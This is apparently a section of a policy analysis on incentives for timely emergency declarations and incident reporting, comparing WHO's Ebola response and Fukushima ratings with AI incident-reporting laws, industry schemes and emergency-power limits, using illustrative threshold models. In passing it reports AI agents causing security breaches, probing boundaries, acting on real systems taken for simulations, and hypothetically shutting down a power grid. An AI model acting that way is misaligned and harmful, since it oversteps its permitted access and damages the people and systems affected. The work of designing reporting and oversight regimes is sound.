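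Sanctions would be hard to enforce. Very few of the countries that went beyond WHO's advice in 2014 told WHO, and some gave no justification when asked. Compulsory dues provided less than a quarter of WHO's programme budget, and governments and other donors gave the rest voluntarily. WHO will therefore be slow to punish its donors. Sanctions on governments also would not make private airlines keep flying. Above all, health ministers deciding whether to report a suspicious cluster of deaths have to believe that the sanctions will work this time, and the barriers that followed the May 2026 declaration gave them little reason to.

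For an AI model that hospitals depend on, a contract with a second supplier is more useful than compensation. Compensation would not get patients' scans read during an interruption, but a second supplier would reduce D, the harm from the interruption, before anyone had to decide.

### Smaller steps before a full declaration

The panel noted that WHO could only declare a full PHEIC or none. It suggested an intermediate level to alert other countries sooner, and wanted the Emergency Committee to meet at that stage. A routine meeting at an early alert is less likely to offend the affected government. That might have helped in June 2014, when WHO staff feared that merely convening the committee would look hostile. The 2024 amendments to the Regulations instead added a level above the PHEIC.

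An intermediate level can speed up the first warning while slowing the full declaration. Take the self-interested official from the original example, with f = 3, m = 2 and a threshold of 0.6. Suppose he can now issue an alert that would cost him only 0.6 if it proved false. If the emergency is real, having issued the alert saves him 0.8 of the 2 he would lose by saying nothing. The alert is better for him than silence when

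0.6(1 − p) < 0.8p, or p > 0.43

A full declaration is better for him than the alert only when

2.4(1 − p) < 1.2p, or p > 0.67

If the odds double every three days, he warns people three days sooner but makes the full declaration about a day later, because the alert has already protected him from part of the blame. This is worthwhile only if the alert brings doctors and money, and governments may wait for the full declaration before sending them. The alert would be useless to him if other countries closed their borders as soon as he issued it, because its f would then be as high as a declaration's.

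Provisional ratings are meant to lower r, because an official who has said that a rating will probably change loses less by changing it. In the original example, cutting r from 1 to 0 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, which brings the declaration forward by about four days.

Fukushima shows that labelling a rating "provisional" is not enough. All of NISA's ratings were provisional, but the agency still left the accident at level 5 for 25 days. Newspapers print the number and drop the qualification, so an official can still expect most of the penalty for revising a rating (r). A published range would be harder to misreport. A fixed timetable might help more. If a regulator had to reissue its rating every three days, a change would look routine, and officials would have to repeatedly sign an unchanged rating as the evidence against it grew.

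### Deadlines and the clocks that start them

Penalties for missing a reporting deadline discourage silence. California gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Fischer and Presta. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours.

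OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before telling Australia. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice at least 26 days sooner, and a 15-day deadline at least 14 days sooner.

Even if Australia had copied the American laws, neither deadline would have applied, because the laws' definitions are so narrow. In New York, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below their state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under laws like these, a company can put its effort into deciding that an event does not qualify.

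An unclear definition has a similar effect. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. LawAI has called voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, backed by a power to investigate serious incidents.

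GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, recommends that the rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. In Congress, the FRONTIER bill would set a 72-hour deadline and list four triggers for a report, three of which require no harm, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. Wider definitions could also lead a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests to send an agency so many trivial reports that nobody notices a serious one. A company with something to hide might do this deliberately.

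The starting point of a reporting deadline matters more than its length. If a 72-hour period starts only when a company is confident that an incident has occurred, which is when OpenAI says it gives notice, the company can postpone its deadline without penalty by investigating for another month. This also puts diligent companies at a disadvantage, because a company that puts fifty engineers on its old records will have to report before a rival that leaves them unread.

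"Discovery" is a better point at which to start the clock, because an email or log entry may show when somebody first knew. But it still gives companies a reason not to look for problems. A clock that starts at the first credible suspicion is harder to manipulate, though regulators could enforce it only if companies kept the evidence. GovAI therefore wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve.

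OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis before the company approaches them, while others want to know at once, The Straits Times reported. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would satisfy both. But the receiving agency would have to forgive mistakes in the first notice, or companies would go back to waiting until they were sure.

A fine for failing to report deters a company only to the extent that it expects to be found out. In the earlier example, a company that would lose 10 by disclosing and 30 if exposed stayed silent when the chance of exposure was below one in three. A fine of 20 would raise the loss from exposure to 50, so the company would stay silent only if the chance was below 20%. Protecting employees who speak up can raise the chance of exposure itself. Senator Chuck Grassley tried in late September 2026 to speed through a bill that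 would shield AI company staff from retaliation, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If such a law raised the chance that an employee exposes an incident from 10% to 30%, the combined chance of exposure in the earlier example would rise from 46% to 58%.

### Protection for early reports

An authority can also reduce the loss from reporting. If legal protection cut the company's loss from disclosure from 10 to 6, the company would stay silent only if the chance of exposure were below 20%, the same threshold as with the fine of 20. The protection would work even on incidents that outsiders are unlikely to find, where a fine has the least effect.

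The technology industry's own proposal offers confidentiality but no legal protection. On 4 August 2026 members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the exchange would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, to learn from them instead of assigning blame. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, report to the exchange within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate" and describe their repairs within 90 days. A company could not excuse itself by saying that its agent had mistaken a real system for a simulation.

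Near misses may be the most useful events to share. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told Infosecurity Magazine that when an agent probes a boundary and fails, the event "never gets published" (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Companies lose little by sharing such events, so confidentiality may be enough to persuade them.

A serious breach is different, because a plaintiff could demand the report in court. SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which keeps pilots' reports confidential. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, but SAFE has no regulator that could make a similar promise. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies can easily join a draft scheme when they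 have nothing embarrassing to report. OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance when it published the draft, Cybersecurity Dive noted, and their agents had caused the best-known breaches.

The US government has moved from threatening companies towards protecting those that report attacks. In October the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its 12 November meeting, members discussed how critical industries such as banking and energy could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

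Reports differ on whom the liability relief would protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian newspaper's account of a Bloomberg story, said officials had asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, described relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Relief for the victims could encourage them to speak, which would make the company behind the agent more likely to be exposed, but relief for that company is riskier.

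Liability relief that does not depend on prompt reporting may not lead companies to report more. Suppose it halves both the loss from disclosure, from 10 to 5, and the loss from exposure, from 30 to 15. The company still stays silent if the chance of exposure is below one in three, and it now has less reason to prevent the next breach. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy group EPIC, opposed a Senate proposal to limit technology firms' liability. GovAI's idea of piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports seems more sensible than a general limit, because a pilot would show whether companies reported more.

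New York protects companies by exempting their incident reports from its public records law, Bot Mutiny reported, so a rival or a plaintiff cannot get them through a records request. But the state then decides when to tell the public. Because it may also want to attract AI companies, secrecy can shift the incentive to delay from the company to the government.

### Raters with less at stake

A government can give the decision to someone else instead of changing the current decider's incentives. An independent rater has no sales to protect and no earlier reassurance to take back, so its f and r should be lower.

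After Fukushima, Japan separated nuclear regulation from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In September 2012 it replaced NISA with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the environment ministry. In August 2013, when about 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water leaked from a tank at the plant, the new regulator rated the leak level 1 and raised the rating to level 3 little more than a week later. NISA had taken longer to move from level 5 to level 7, but a leaking tank is far easier to assess than three melting reactors, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of independence.

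Whether AI incidents are investigated independently has so far depended on the company. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI found that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. It wants independent investigations to be compulsory for serious incidents. Under the White House accord, companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract stands to lose personally by declaring an emergency, just as an official does. The FRONTIER bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent.

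Anthropic's draft federal bill would take part of the decision away from the companies. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would have to report any imminent serious risk to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A judge has little to gain from either ruling. But the department would decide whether to go to court, and it also promotes American business, a conflict close to the one NISA faced. The bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, so an agency with less interest in the industry could not act first.

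In an open letter, 350 scientists from 31 countries proposed an international body that would receive reports of breaches from companies and publish them, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. One signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, compared it to independent investigations of air accidents. Such a body would not depend on any one company, but it would depend on governments, including those that host the largest developers. WHO also depends on governments, and the Ebola panel thought its culture was poorly suited to challenging member states. A body without a treaty behind it would probably find this even harder.

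Independence can also make an agency too quick to declare an emergency. Suppose a safety agency would be blamed for every disaster but would bear almost none of the cost of a shutdown, so that f = 0.2 and m = 5. Its threshold would be 0.04, as low as that of the official who wanted a reward.

### Limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute proposes that AI emergency declarations require objective findings, which could come from a technical body independent of the company involved. It also proposes three limits, aimed mainly at inflated declarations. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short window, such as 14 days. It would then expire after a fixed period, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list in advance which powers apply, leaving out the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

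In 2021, Pennsylvania voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The governor therefore can't prolong an emergency alone, whereas the president can renew his own emergencies under the federal National Emergencies Act, and dozens have lasted for years.

Automatic expiry makes a declaration less useful to a governor who wants lasting powers. It may also make an honest governor quicker to declare an emergency, because a false alarm that ends by itself after three weeks does him less political harm than one he has to cancel in public.

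The vote can have the opposite effect. A governor whose opponents control the legislature may expect them to reject a justified declaration, which would embarrass him as much as a false alarm. Declarations about slow-moving dangers are the most vulnerable to rejection. In an epidemic that doubles every four weeks, cases would be only about two-thirds higher when the 21 days ran out. Legislators would see closed shops but not yet full hospitals, and might well vote to end the emergency just before the need for it became obvious.

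In response to the objection about speed, Cato says that none of its reforms would stop a governor from acting in the first hours. That is true of expiry and ratification, but the objective finding has to come before the declaration. If an independent body needed a week to establish that an AI agent had shut down a power grid, a governor who was already fairly sure would have to wait. Legislators could fix this by requiring the finding for renewal instead. They could also write in an exception for the powers an AI emergency is most likely to need, because a governor with no authority over data centres has less reason to declare an emergency over a model running in one.

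California may soon have to settle such questions. Its 18 November recommendations for AI safety laws include ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### The example with the remedies added

The original example had a reluctant official with costs f = 3 and m = 2, and an eager one with the same costs who also expected a reward of 2.8 for declaring. Society's threshold was 0.1. The table applies one remedy of each kind to both officials. All the numbers are illustrative.

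| Remedy | What changes | Reluctant official | Eager official |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.6, 11 days late | 0.04, 4 days early |
| Insurance | f falls from 3 to 1.5 | 0.43, 8 days late | Declares whatever the danger |
| Deadline with a fine | m rises from 2 to 4 | 0.43, 8 days late | 0.03, 6 days early |
| Expiry and a vote | b halves, and the vote costs him 0.5 | 0.7, 13 days late | 0.42, 8 days late |
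| Insurance, fine, expiry and vote | All of the above | 0.36, 7 days late | 0.11, on time |
| Independent rater decides | f = 1, m = 4, no reward | 0.2, 4 days late | 0.2, 4 days late |

Halving f and doubling m have the same effect on the reluctant official, but not on the eager one. If insurance cuts the cost of a false alarm to 1.5, the eager official's reward (b = 2.8) exceeds it, and he would declare an emergency with no evidence. A legislature that pays for declarations therefore needs some check on b as well.

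Expiry and a vote together overcorrect the eager official, who goes from declaring four days early to eight days late, and they make the reluctant official even slower. Adding insurance and a fine brings the eager official almost exactly to society's threshold, but the reluctant one still waits a week too long. A government that does not know which sort of official it will have in the next emergency cannot choose one set of payments and penalties that suits both.

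The independent rater avoids that problem because its threshold does not depend on what the official wants, but it still needs to receive the evidence promptly. If the company passed on its records six days after the official would have seen them, the rater would declare between nine and ten days late, barely better than the reluctant official with no remedy.
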